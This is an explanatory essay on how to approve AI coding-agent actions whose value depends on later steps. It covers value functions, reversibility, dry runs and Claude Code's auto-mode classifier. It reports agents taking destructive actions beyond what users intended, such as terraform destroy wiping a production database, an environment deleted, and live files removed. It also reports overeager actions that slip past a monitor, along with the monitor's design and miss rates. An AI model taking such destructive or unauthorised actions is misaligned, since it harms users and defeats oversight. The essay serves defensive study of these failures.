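# Judging a Single AI Action by the Steps Meant to Follow It

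## Why some actions cannot be judged alone

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, usually with a language model choosing each action after receiving the result of the last. Because some actions can do damage, many agents need approval before they act. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to repair a software project that no longer compiles, and the agent asks to delete the build directory, the folder where the compiler puts its output. On its own, the deletion destroys files and repairs nothing. But the same command is routine as the first half of a clean rebuild, because the compiler can recreate the whole folder from the source code, and stale files from an earlier build sometimes cause the new one to fail.

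Whoever approves a command has to know, or guess, what the agent will do afterwards. A mistake can destroy more than a folder of compiler output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a coding model, gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of simple instructions that can involve commands that lose data or corrupt a repository. Agents have destroyed files that people wanted to keep.

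A *step*, or action, is one thing the agent does before its environment or an approver responds, such as running a command, making a move in a game or writing a line of reasoning. The *approver* is the person or program that judges the step, either to let it run or to score it for training. The *continuation* is whatever the agent does after that step, and the *plan* is the continuation it intends or declares ("delete the folder, then rebuild"). The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing a step in each situation, which need not be written down. For a language model, the policy is the computation the trained network uses to turn a situation into probabilities for the next action.

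What an agent plans to do can differ from what its policy leads it to do. An agent may announce a rebuild and fully intend to do it, but its policy may still lead it, three times in ten, to hit an error, start investigating something else and stop with the folder empty.

### The value of a step

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, has a standard way of counting what comes later. Sutton and Barto set it out in their textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each moment the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The value of taking an action is then

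$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation (the project with its broken build), $a$ is the step being judged (the deletion), and $r(s,a)$ is the immediate gain or loss from that step. The new situation is $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, because the same step does not always lead to the same situation. The textbook's version also shrinks later rewards by a discount rate, but a repair job is short enough that ignoring the discount does no harm.

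$Q$ and $V$ are both defined for a particular policy, so the same deletion has a different value when a reliable agent does it than when a careless one does.

Trainers often compare a step with the agent's usual behaviour using the *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains it as how much better it is to take one action and then return to the policy than to follow the policy throughout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

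Under this formula, an approver with the right $V$ can still judge steps one at a time, because $V$ already counts everything that comes later. Sutton and Barto note that, with the value function of the best possible policy, choosing whichever step looks best right now also gives the best long-run result. But solving for $V$ exactly requires accurate knowledge of how the environment responds, enough computing power, and a description of the state that includes everything about the past that matters for the future. Sutton and Barto say these assumptions rarely hold in practice. Backgammon meets the first and third, but its roughly 10<sup>20</sup> states are too many to compute $V$ exactly. An approver looking at a deletion command often also lacks a full description of the state, because the command doesn't show what is in the folder or whether the source code is complete.

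### Three questions about one deletion

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that leaving the broken build directory alone is worth 2, since parts of the old output may still be usable. Deleting it and rebuilding successfully is worth 10, and deleting it without ever rebuilding is worth −10. In the formula, the deletion contributes −10 immediately, and a completed rebuild adds 20. If the agent completes the rebuild with probability $p$, the deletion is worth $20p - 10$.

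An approver who looks at this request could be answering any of three questions:

1. Is the step good if nothing follows it?
2. Is it good if the agent then does what it is likely to do? This is the *expected continuation*, with the agent's failures counted.
3. Is it good if the agent then does the best it could? This is the *best continuation*, whether or not the agent would take it.

| What follows the deletion | Value of deleting | Verdict, against 2 for leaving the build alone |
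|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | Refuse |
| Expected continuation | 20p − 10 | Allow only if p is above 0.6 |
| Best continuation | 10 | Allow |

For an agent that finishes half of its rebuilds, the three values are −10, 0 and 10. The approvers can arrive at these different values while agreeing on all the facts.

Judging an action without considering later ones is the right method when actions don't affect one another. Sutton and Barto call an agent "myopic" if it tries to maximize only its immediate reward, and note that such an agent would do perfectly well if each action influenced only its own reward. When actions also affect what comes after them, a myopic agent can cut itself off from larger rewards later.

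"Nothing follows" can also mean, more usefully, that the agent stops while the world carries on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to train agents to avoid needless damage. It compares a simulated future in which the agent takes the step and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing from the start. In one example, the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact right after the step, but it breaks when it reaches the end of the belt, even if the agent does nothing more. Only comparing the two futures reveals this damage.

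In the same paper's example, an agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs, so a flat rule against irreversible steps would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a penalty for disruption from the reward for the task, so that a good enough omelette outweighs the broken eggs. This works only because the agent adds up rewards over the whole task. An approver who considered only the egg-breaking would count the penalty but not the reward for the omelette.

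Sutton and Barto's golf example shows the gap between the expected and the best continuation. A player who only uses a putter needs six strokes from the tee, while the best play, two drives and a putt, takes three. The value of a first drive that stops partway down the course depends on who is playing. It is an excellent shot for a player who will use the driver again, but it leaves a long string of putts for one who goes back to the putter. Even the best continuation can include bad luck. If a missing library would defeat a perfect agent one time in ten, the third row of the table drops from 10 to 8. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether the expected or the best continuation settles what a person ought to do.

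An approver who permits a deletion can block a bad next step but can't make the agent rebuild, so the expected continuation seems to be the one that matters. But someone has to estimate $p$. *BuildBench* (2025), which tests how well agents compile real open-source software, gives a rough reference point. One agent, CompileAgent running on GPT-4o, produced every expected program file for 50.7% of projects and at least one for 56.8%, both below 0.6. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a project that compiled last week is surely easier than one the agent has never met, so $p$ is probably a good deal higher for a present-day agent in a familiar project, though the approver would have to find out how much higher. *BuildBench* also shows how easy it is to overestimate $p$, because earlier methods counted a build as complete if it left at least one program file behind, which a failed build can also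 do.

Using the advantage does not solve this problem. If an agent with $p$ = 0.8 deletes the folder half the time and leaves it alone the other half, deleting is worth 6, the agent's average is 4, and the advantage of deleting is +2. If an agent with $p$ = 0.1 always deletes the folder, deleting and the agent's average are both worth −8, so the advantage is zero. The advantage compares an action with the agent's own average behavior, which is useful for deciding how to adjust that behavior. But deciding whether to permit the deletion requires comparing it with leaving the folder alone.

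### What a backup changes

Suppose the agent first copies the folder somewhere safe, so that a failed rebuild is worth −1 instead of −10. The deletion is then worth $10p - (1 - p)$, or $11p - 1$, and it beats leaving things alone when $p$ is above 3/11, about 0.27. Even CompileAgent's figures are well above that. If the copy could restore the broken build exactly and without any effort, failure would be worth the same 2 as doing nothing, the threshold would fall to zero, and the approver could stop asking about the plan. But if the folder held the only copy of something worth 100, the agent would need to succeed about 93% of the time.

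Reversibility reduces what the approver must know about the plan, because it is much easier to be confident that a probability is above one in four than above three in five, let alone nine in ten.

Restoring a backup is also a later step, but backups are valuable because someone other than the agent can take that step. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or system responsible can already write it back without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A deleted public message does not meet the last condition, because its readers may remember it. The paper sorts agent actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. R1 requires exact restoration, R2 allows a bounded difference that the responsible party accepts, and R4 includes any action the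 system doesn't recognise. By default, the paper's gate asks for approval for actions in R2 and above.

This approach is attractive because an approver might be able to look up reversibility in advance, whereas $p$ is a forecast about behaviour. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in the middle of a task, takes this idea furthest. It defines a "reversibility ratio" that depends only on the tools a task involves, so it can be known before the agent starts. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments are a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because they show that whether a step is reversible can also depend on what other people do afterwards. The researchers let an agent edit a file, had another writer change the same file, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file exactly to its earlier state but erased the other writer's work. A more careful procedure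 that merged the two versions kept edits in separate paragraphs but left overlapping ones for someone to resolve.

Even if a step can be undone, it may never be. Krakovna and colleagues measure damage by how many situations the agent could still reach if it acted as well as possible from then on. By that measure, deleting a folder that the compiler can recreate does very little damage, even if the agent never recreates it. An approver who treats this measure as a forecast of what the agent will do will therefore judge the action too leniently.

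### Two errors, and the reverse case

An approver can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is refusing a step that the plan justifies. The agent would have finished the rebuild, but the developer keeps a broken build worth 2 instead of getting a working one worth 10. A *false negative* is allowing a step because of a plan that the agent never carries out, which leaves the developer at −10 instead of 2. The developer loses 8 from the first mistake and 12 from the second, so the threshold is 12/(12 + 8), or 0.6. A backup reduces the loss from the second mistake from 12 to 3 and doesn't change the loss from the first.

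If an agent completes nine rebuilds in ten, an approver who blocks every deletion gives up an average of 6 per request, so refusing everything is not a safe default. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it doesn't want them to check in more than necessary on simple tasks, or to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. An agent can also carry out a plan exactly and still fail the user if the plan rests on a wrong guess about what the user wanted. In its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to such assumptions and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

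The deletion looks bad alone but may be fine in context, while other steps are harmless alone and harmful together. Agents routinely read customer files and fetch web pages, but an agent that reads a customer's file and then fetches a page whose address contains the customer's details has leaked them. This case is a little easier for the approver than the deletion, because the file read is already in the record when the fetch comes up for approval, so the approver needs to remember earlier steps more than predict later ones.

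Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that tracks whether an agent has read data. Once it has, the guard moves any call that could send something outside into the strictest class, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by now an old model, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and could be tied to a particular action. The guard would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a rule that only separates reading from writing would have required it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have made only slightly more approval requests, 1,904 against 1,895. However, they did not run an agent under the guard. All 11 extra catches also came from treating web fetches as a possible way to send data out. When they counted a fetch as an ordinary read, the total fell back to 18. The guard caught a combination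 its designers had anticipated, but a harmful pair of actions that no rule covered could still pass as two ordinary steps.

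## Deleting before rebuilding: incidents with AI agents

In the build directory example, the approver knows what the folder holds and doubts only whether the agent will rebuild it. In one well-documented loss, however, the owner knew the agent's plan and agreed with it but was wrong about what the command would delete.

### The DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering and machine learning online. He described the night of 26 February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do the work with Terraform.

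Terraform creates, changes and deletes cloud resources, such as servers and databases, until they match a written description. It keeps a record, called the *state file*, of the real resources it manages. If a resource is missing from that file, Terraform treats it as nonexistent. The evening then went like this:

1. Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as his course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate.
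2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When Claude ran Terraform, it had no record of any existing resources and started creating a full set.
3. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked why there were so many, and cancelled the run. Some of them already existed by then.
4. He told Claude to work out which resources were new, using AWS's own command-line tool, and to delete only those.
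5. During the cleanup he copied the old Terraform folder, state file included, to the new computer. He pointed Claude to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
6. Claude unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
7. Claude reported that it could not finish the cleanup as it had been doing it and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. Its reason was that Terraform had created the duplicates, so Terraform was the cleaner way to remove them. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.

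The old state file listed the course platform, so the command deleted the platform, including its database, automatic database snapshots, private network and load balancers. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick answer, he had to upgrade his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

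Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not the deletion. While the old state file was missing, `terraform destroy` could have removed only the duplicates, because Terraform had no record of anything else. The production system became vulnerable when the old file was restored.

The agent carried out its plan, so an estimate of how likely it was to do so would have been high and would not have revealed the problem. In the formula for the value of a step, $Q(s,a)$, Grigorev understood the action $a$ but misjudged the situation $s$. Asking for the plan would have given him only the explanation he already had, but a list of what the command was about to delete would have included the production database.

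He could also have caught the problem by looking back at the earlier steps, as with the customer file and the web fetch. Almost any approver would allow a command that unpacks an archive, which is usually harmless and was dangerous here only because of the `destroy` that followed.

### An outage at Amazon Web Services

The DataTalks.Club cleanup was supposed to delete some things permanently. A December 2025 incident at AWS seems to have involved deleting in order to rebuild, though less about it is public and the company disputes the blame.

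*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, Financial Times, 2026) reported that a system customers use to explore their cloud costs went down for 13 hours in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times about at least two outages in which engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervening.

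Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It called the report of a second outage entirely false. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

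These two accounts are easier to reconcile than the argument between the two organisations suggests. A role with too many permissions explains why a deletion could go through, but not why the agent chose to delete the environment. In its statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent made that choice. What the engineer saw and agreed to is still unknown. It could have been the whole plan, a general instruction to fix something, or nothing after the first request.

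If the Financial Times reported the plan correctly, knowing it would have helped the approver, provided the approver also knew that customers depended on the environment. Deleting and recreating a test environment is routine, but doing it to a live one guarantees an interruption even if every later step succeeds. On the invented scale from the build directory example, a completed rebuild is worth 10 and leaving things alone is worth 2. If each hour of outage subtracts 1, a rebuild that is certain to succeed but takes $h$ hours is worth $10 - h$, which beats leaving things alone only when $h$ is below 8. At 13 hours it is worth −3. An approver who asks only whether the agent will finish the job overlooks the harm from the outage.

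Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to production systems, which suggests that the company, too, thought a check was missing as well as a setting being wrong. Peer review would help most with a plan like this one, where anyone who heard it and knew which system it concerned would see the problem.

### A test copy with links to live files

A third case, from September 2026, looks almost exactly like the build-directory example. It is the least certain of the three, because the press coverage is based on a Reddit post that either its author or the site has since deleted.

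TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, the project's own script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to delete the old copy first.

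The old copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location on the disk, in this case to the developer's live files. The cleanup script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 of those were files the agent was meant to delete, and the other 48,218 were live.

The two articles differ on how the script went wrong. In one, the agent failed to recognise that the junctions were only pointers. In the other, the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested beneath them. The second version is more worrying, because an approver who checked whether the script handled junctions would have found code that did and might well have stopped checking.

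The deletion also affected the folder where Git, the version-control system, keeps a project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents. The developer admitted that they had not properly used GitHub or another off-site copy.

Here the plan was exactly what the developer had asked for. Even an agent certain to rebuild the mirror would have destroyed the live files first, so more confidence in the rebuild would only have made an approver more likely to say yes. The approver needed to know where 614 folders led.

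A dry run, in which the script lists the files it would delete without deleting any, would have revealed the problem. The total would have been more than seven times the size of the old mirror. An approver doesn't need to understand junctions to see that such a number is badly wrong and stop. But the dry run has to follow the same links as the deletion, because one that skipped the junctions would have listed only 7,332 files and made the deletion look safe.

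### Building the replacement first

Engineers dealt with rebuilds that fail halfway long before AI agents existed, and several of their standard practices make it unnecessary to predict what happens next.

The simplest is to build in a new place and then swap. For the build directory, the agent would:

1. compile the project into a new, empty folder;
2. check that the result works;
3. rename the old folder out of the way and give the new one its name;
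4. delete the old folder later, or never.

The new folder starts empty, so it also avoids the stale files that made a clean rebuild attractive in the first place. If the compiler fails, the old folder is still there. A successful build is worth 10 and a failed one leaves the developer with the original 2, so the attempt is worth

$$10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p$$

This is more than 2 for any $p$ above zero. A perfect backup has the same effect on the threshold, but somebody has to restore it if the build fails, while build-then-swap needs no repair.

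The old folder still has to be deleted eventually, but the approver now approves or rejects the deletion after a working replacement exists. They can test the replacement, which is much easier than predicting whether an agent will produce one. Under this arrangement, an agent that compiles successfully only half the time is acceptable.

A proposed change on GitHub to Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, uses the method for a single settings file. The program writes the new settings to a temporary file with a random name and then renames it over the old one. The rename is *atomic*, meaning that another program will find either the complete old file or the complete new one. The change also makes the program stop with an error if it had trouble reading the old settings. Otherwise it could build a clean but incomplete file from whatever it managed to read, and replace a damaged original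 that still held more. The check has to come before the rename because swapping protects the old file only when the build fails, not when it succeeds with the wrong contents.

For a live service, the equivalent is to start the new environment next to the old one, test it, and redirect customers' traffic once it works. Engineers often call this a blue-green deployment. If Kiro's engineers had required it, a slow or failed rebuild would have delayed an improvement without taking Cost Explorer down. The method costs more, because both environments run at once for a while, and it is awkward for anything that keeps changing. A copied database goes out of date as soon as customers write to the original, so engineers have to keep the two in sync until the switch.

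Build-then-swap would have helped less with the test copy. The agent could have built a fresh mirror in a new folder without deleting anything, and the developer would have had a working test environment that day. But if the same script had later cleared out the old mirror, it would have followed the same junctions to the same live files. Build-then-swap removes the risk that the rebuild never happens, though the deletion can still hit the wrong target.

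### Changes that take effect together

Databases have their own way of making a sequence of steps safe to interrupt. A *transaction* groups several commands so that either all of them take effect or none does. Suppose an agent has to replace a course's leaderboard with a corrected one. Without a transaction, it deletes the old rows, and if it then crashes, the course has no leaderboard. With one, it works like this:

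1. `BEGIN` opens the transaction.
2. The agent deletes the old rows. With the usual settings, everyone else still sees them.
3. It inserts the corrected rows and counts them.
4. `COMMIT` makes both changes permanent. If the agent issues `ROLLBACK` instead, or the connection drops, the database discards both.

The database can do this because, until the commit, it keeps enough information to restore the old rows. An approver can therefore allow the deletion without judging whether the agent will insert the new rows. The decision moves to the commit, when both the deletion and the insertion have been made and anyone can inspect them. However, a transaction that waits for a person can lock the affected rows and hold up other users until somebody answers.

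Commands typed into an ordinary terminal have no such protection. Each takes effect separately, so when one step of a plan fails, the remaining steps can still run. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to his report, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the agent failed to create the folder but continued as though it existed, and the moves then overwrote all but one of the files.

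The proposed explanation, which is plausible but unproven, is that Windows renames a file when told to move it to a folder that doesn't exist, so each file took the same name and replaced the one before. Gupta warned that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows commands and had written the analysis with AI help, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. If he is right, the plan was harmless and each move was reasonable to approve, as long as the first step had worked. Most terminals let a user chain commands so that a reported failure stops the rest. But the agent attributed the loss to a command that had "likely failed silently", and a chain only stops for failures it can detect. Checking that the folder existed before moving anything into it would have caught the failure whether or not it was reported.

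Transactions are also limited to changes to the data inside the database, so a rollback can't unsend an email or bring back a deleted file. Some database systems commit automatically when a user deletes a whole table, so a later rollback can't undo the deletion. A transaction couldn't have protected Grigorev's data, because `terraform destroy` removed the database server itself.

### Terraform's plan and its order of replacement

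Terraform has a built-in dry run, `terraform plan`, which compares the written description with the state file and the resources it can find, then prints what it would do. It marks each resource it would create with a plus sign and each one it would destroy with a minus sign, and gives the totals on the last line. The command `terraform plan -destroy` previews a full deletion in the same format. Normally `terraform destroy` also prints this list and waits for the user to type "yes". In the timeline of his account, Grigorev attributes the loss to an "auto-approve" command. Auto-approve is Terraform's option for skipping that confirmation.

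A Terraform plan differs from the plan an agent declares, such as this agent's stated intent to remove duplicates. Terraform computes its list from the same state file that the deletion will use, so the list would have included the course database whatever the agent believed it was doing. Grigorev's experience that evening is some evidence that such lists work even when the reader is tired. He first noticed trouble when he saw a long list of resources to create, which he recognised as absurd because the infrastructure already existed. He stopped that run, but some resources had already been created.

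A user can also save the plan to a file and have Terraform apply exactly that file. If the state has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform stops with an error. This guards against what happened at DataTalks.Club, where the inventory changed between the decision to clean up and the command that did it. Terraform would have stopped with an error if given a deletion plan saved before the archive was unpacked, and a plan made after the unpacking would have listed the production system.

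Someone still has to read the list carefully. It can run to hundreds of lines, and the line for a database may not make clear that its automatic snapshots will be deleted too, which Grigorev had not expected. The list is also only as accurate as the state file. The first plan that night listed a working platform as something to build from scratch.

Terraform can change the order of a replacement as well. When a change can't be made to an existing resource, Terraform by default destroys the resource before creating a new one, so a failed creation leaves nothing. With the setting `create_before_destroy`, Terraform creates the replacement first, moves whatever depended on the old resource over to it, and then destroys the original. If the creation fails, the original survives. This setting implements build-then-swap in one line of a configuration file, so an approver who sees it there doesn't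 need to ask whether the agent will come back and finish.

Creating the replacement before destroying the original works well for a web server, which is interchangeable with any other server running the same software. It can go badly wrong with a database. The new database is ready within minutes but empty, and Terraform then destroys the old one with all its contents. Both steps succeed in the recommended order, but the data is lost unless somebody copied it across in between. Sometimes two resources also can't share a name even briefly, and the creation fails until someone renames one of them.

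Resources that nobody should delete in passing are better protected by an outright block. Terraform has a setting that makes any plan to destroy a given resource fail, and AWS can reject requests to delete a protected database. After his loss, Grigorev switched on deletion protection in both places, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups outside Terraform's control. He notes that someone with enough permissions can still turn the protections off from the command line. But doing so takes a separate step, which, unlike a cleanup command, looks suspicious to an approver who knows nothing about the plan. Grigorev also stopped letting agents run Terraform. He now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself, which is manageable for one course platform but would be slow for a company that changes its systems dozens of times a day.

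## What the reviewer of each command sees in coding agents

Most people who use a coding agent are less careful than Grigorev now is and rely on *permission prompts*, in which the agent pauses before running a command and the user reads the command and answers yes or no. Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command in its original default mode, now called Manual, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an alternative in March 2026.

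A prompt for the build directory might show `rm -rf build`, which deletes the folder without asking for confirmation. The command doesn't mention a rebuild, and the user can approve it without scrolling up to see whether the agent explained it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classes the raw command on a single line as the least informative kind of approval request, and also the most common in real products. Previews of file changes and written plans are more informative. Even a complete command can hide its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

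### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attentive user would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless, so the rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Other evidence for *approval fatigue*, the habit of clicking yes without reading, is stronger. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules covered Python or similar interpreters, which in effect allows nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts.

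In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, then normally waits for the user's approval before editing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action.

People may judge better when they can see what comes next, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The "no" button on a plan means "keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a different library or a smaller change. A plan also arrives once, before any work has been done, while a prompt interrupts work in progress. The 39% rejection rate for plans does show that people read them and form opinions about them, but the 3% rate for prompts doesn't show that people do the same with prompts.

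### The three tiers of auto mode

In auto mode a second model, called the *classifier*, reviews actions in the user's place. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic's current documentation makes it the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts actions into three tiers:

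1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do commands that the user has specifically pre-approved, although auto mode suspends any pre-approval broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web fetches and changes to files outside the project.

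Although the `build` folder is inside the project, `rm -rf build` belongs to the third tier because it is a shell command and not a file edit.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting prompts again.

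The classifier's instructions are mostly about whether the user authorised an action. The classifier checks whether the action is of a dangerous kind and, if so, whether the user asked for it. Anything the agent decided by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, so "clean up old branches" doesn't permit mass-deleting branches on a shared server.

This question differs from those in the build-directory example because the classifier doesn't have to estimate $p$, the probability that the agent finishes the rebuild. It can look for permission in what the user wrote. But a user who asks for a repair rarely mentions the build folder. The default rules block irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session and allow ordinary file operations in the working directory. A folder that the compiler can recreate presumably falls under the second rule. If so, the classifier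 allows the deletion whether or not the agent intends to rebuild.

### Why the classifier doesn't get the agent's explanation

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's *tool calls*, which are the commands and requests the agent issues. The current version also receives the project's file of standing instructions but no longer receives read-only lookups. Claude Code removes everything the agent wrote in its own words and the results of its commands.

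For the broken build, the classifier would get the user's request to fix it, the compile command without its error message, and `rm -rf build`. It would not get the agent's remark that stale files are causing the failure and that it will recompile right afterwards, although an approver who wants to know the plan would look there first.

Anthropic doesn't show the classifier the agent's explanations because an agent could talk it into a bad decision. The agent might write that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, or that the target was "definitely agent-owned". An agent can do this without meaning to deceive, as Grigorev found with `terraform destroy`.

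Command results are left out for a different reason. They can include web pages and files that contain *prompt injections*, hostile instructions planted for an agent to find and obey, and these can't sway a classifier that never receives them. The classifier also rarely needs the results to judge a command. For example, sending the user's passwords to an unknown address is wrong whatever prompted the agent to do it.

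Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others:

- When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the command results, it did worse at catching *overeager* actions, where the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would allow. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.
- When it received tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

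The first comparison is the best evidence against showing an approver the plan, but it isn't very strong. Anthropic gives no figures, and it added the agent's prose and the command results together, so either could have caused the worse result. Most importantly, the overeagerness test contains only actions that somebody considered dangerous. A plan would be most useful for steps that look dangerous but aren't, and the test has none of these, so it can't measure that benefit.

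Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to hiding the results. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. A dry run would have the same problem, because its list of files is a command result. In the test-copy case, the agent could have done a dry run and still proposed the deletion, and the classifier would never have received the suspicious total. To address this, Anthropic now provides an optional setting through which the user's own software can attach a note to a result for the classifier to read.

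### Chains of commands

In many shells, `&&` joins commands into a chain that stops when one reports failure. The classifier treats the whole chain as one action, because otherwise an agent could put a harmless command first and run a dangerous one on the same approval. Similarly, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers the script's contents.

The rule was made to catch bad chains of commands, but it also helps with good ones. In `rm -rf build && make`, the classifier reviews the deletion and the rebuild together, so it sees part of the plan without having to trust the agent's description of it. Once the classifier approves the command, the shell will start the rebuild after the deletion, even if the agent would otherwise have moved on to something else.

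Chaining the commands removes the risk that the agent never attempts the rebuild. Suppose an agent that deletes the folder attempts the rebuild 80% of the time, and 70% of attempts succeed. With separate commands, $p$ is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and deleting is worth 20 × 0.56 − 10 = 1.2, less than the 2 for leaving the folder alone. With a chain, $p$ is 0.7 and deleting is worth 4. If the compiler fails, the folder is still lost, unless the chain follows build-then-swap and puts the deletion last.

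Another of Anthropic's current rules has the classifier look further ahead. When the agent commits or pushes a change to an automated deployment script, the classifier checks whether the change would send secrets out once the script runs. The user can clear the block only by naming that later effect, so saying "go ahead and push" is not enough.

### Checking what a reset would destroy

The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's tracked files to their last committed version. It does no damage if everything is committed, but it can delete a day's work if the developer hasn't committed it. The text of the command is the same in both cases, so a classifier that receives only the text cannot determine whether work will be lost.

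Claude Code now runs `git status` itself before a command that would discard any uncommitted work, and reports to the classifier whether such work exists. In the notation used earlier, this result describes part of the situation $s$ but not what the agent will do next. Because the program runs a fixed check, the agent can't distort the result in its own favour.

The check won't help much with the build directory. Developers usually tell Git to ignore compiler output, and `git status` doesn't list ignored files by default. If somebody had stored a local database in an ignored folder, `git status` could show no changes, and deleting the folder would still destroy the database.

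Sometimes a command doesn't identify its target. `rm -rf "$VAR"`, for example, deletes whatever folder the variable names. If the classifier can't find where the agent set the variable, it blocks the command until the user names the path or the agent writes it out. This delays the agent by a few seconds and shows the approver which folder would be deleted.

Some evidence suggests that supplying facts of this kind works. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as the state of the Git repository and whether it was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic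 changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the Git check in particular.

### How often auto mode gets it wrong

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. The second stage removes most of these false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had blocked.

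To test the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 overeager actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The collection also includes only overreach that somebody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a *PR*, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. These errors were about what the user meant and did not depend on what the agent would do next.

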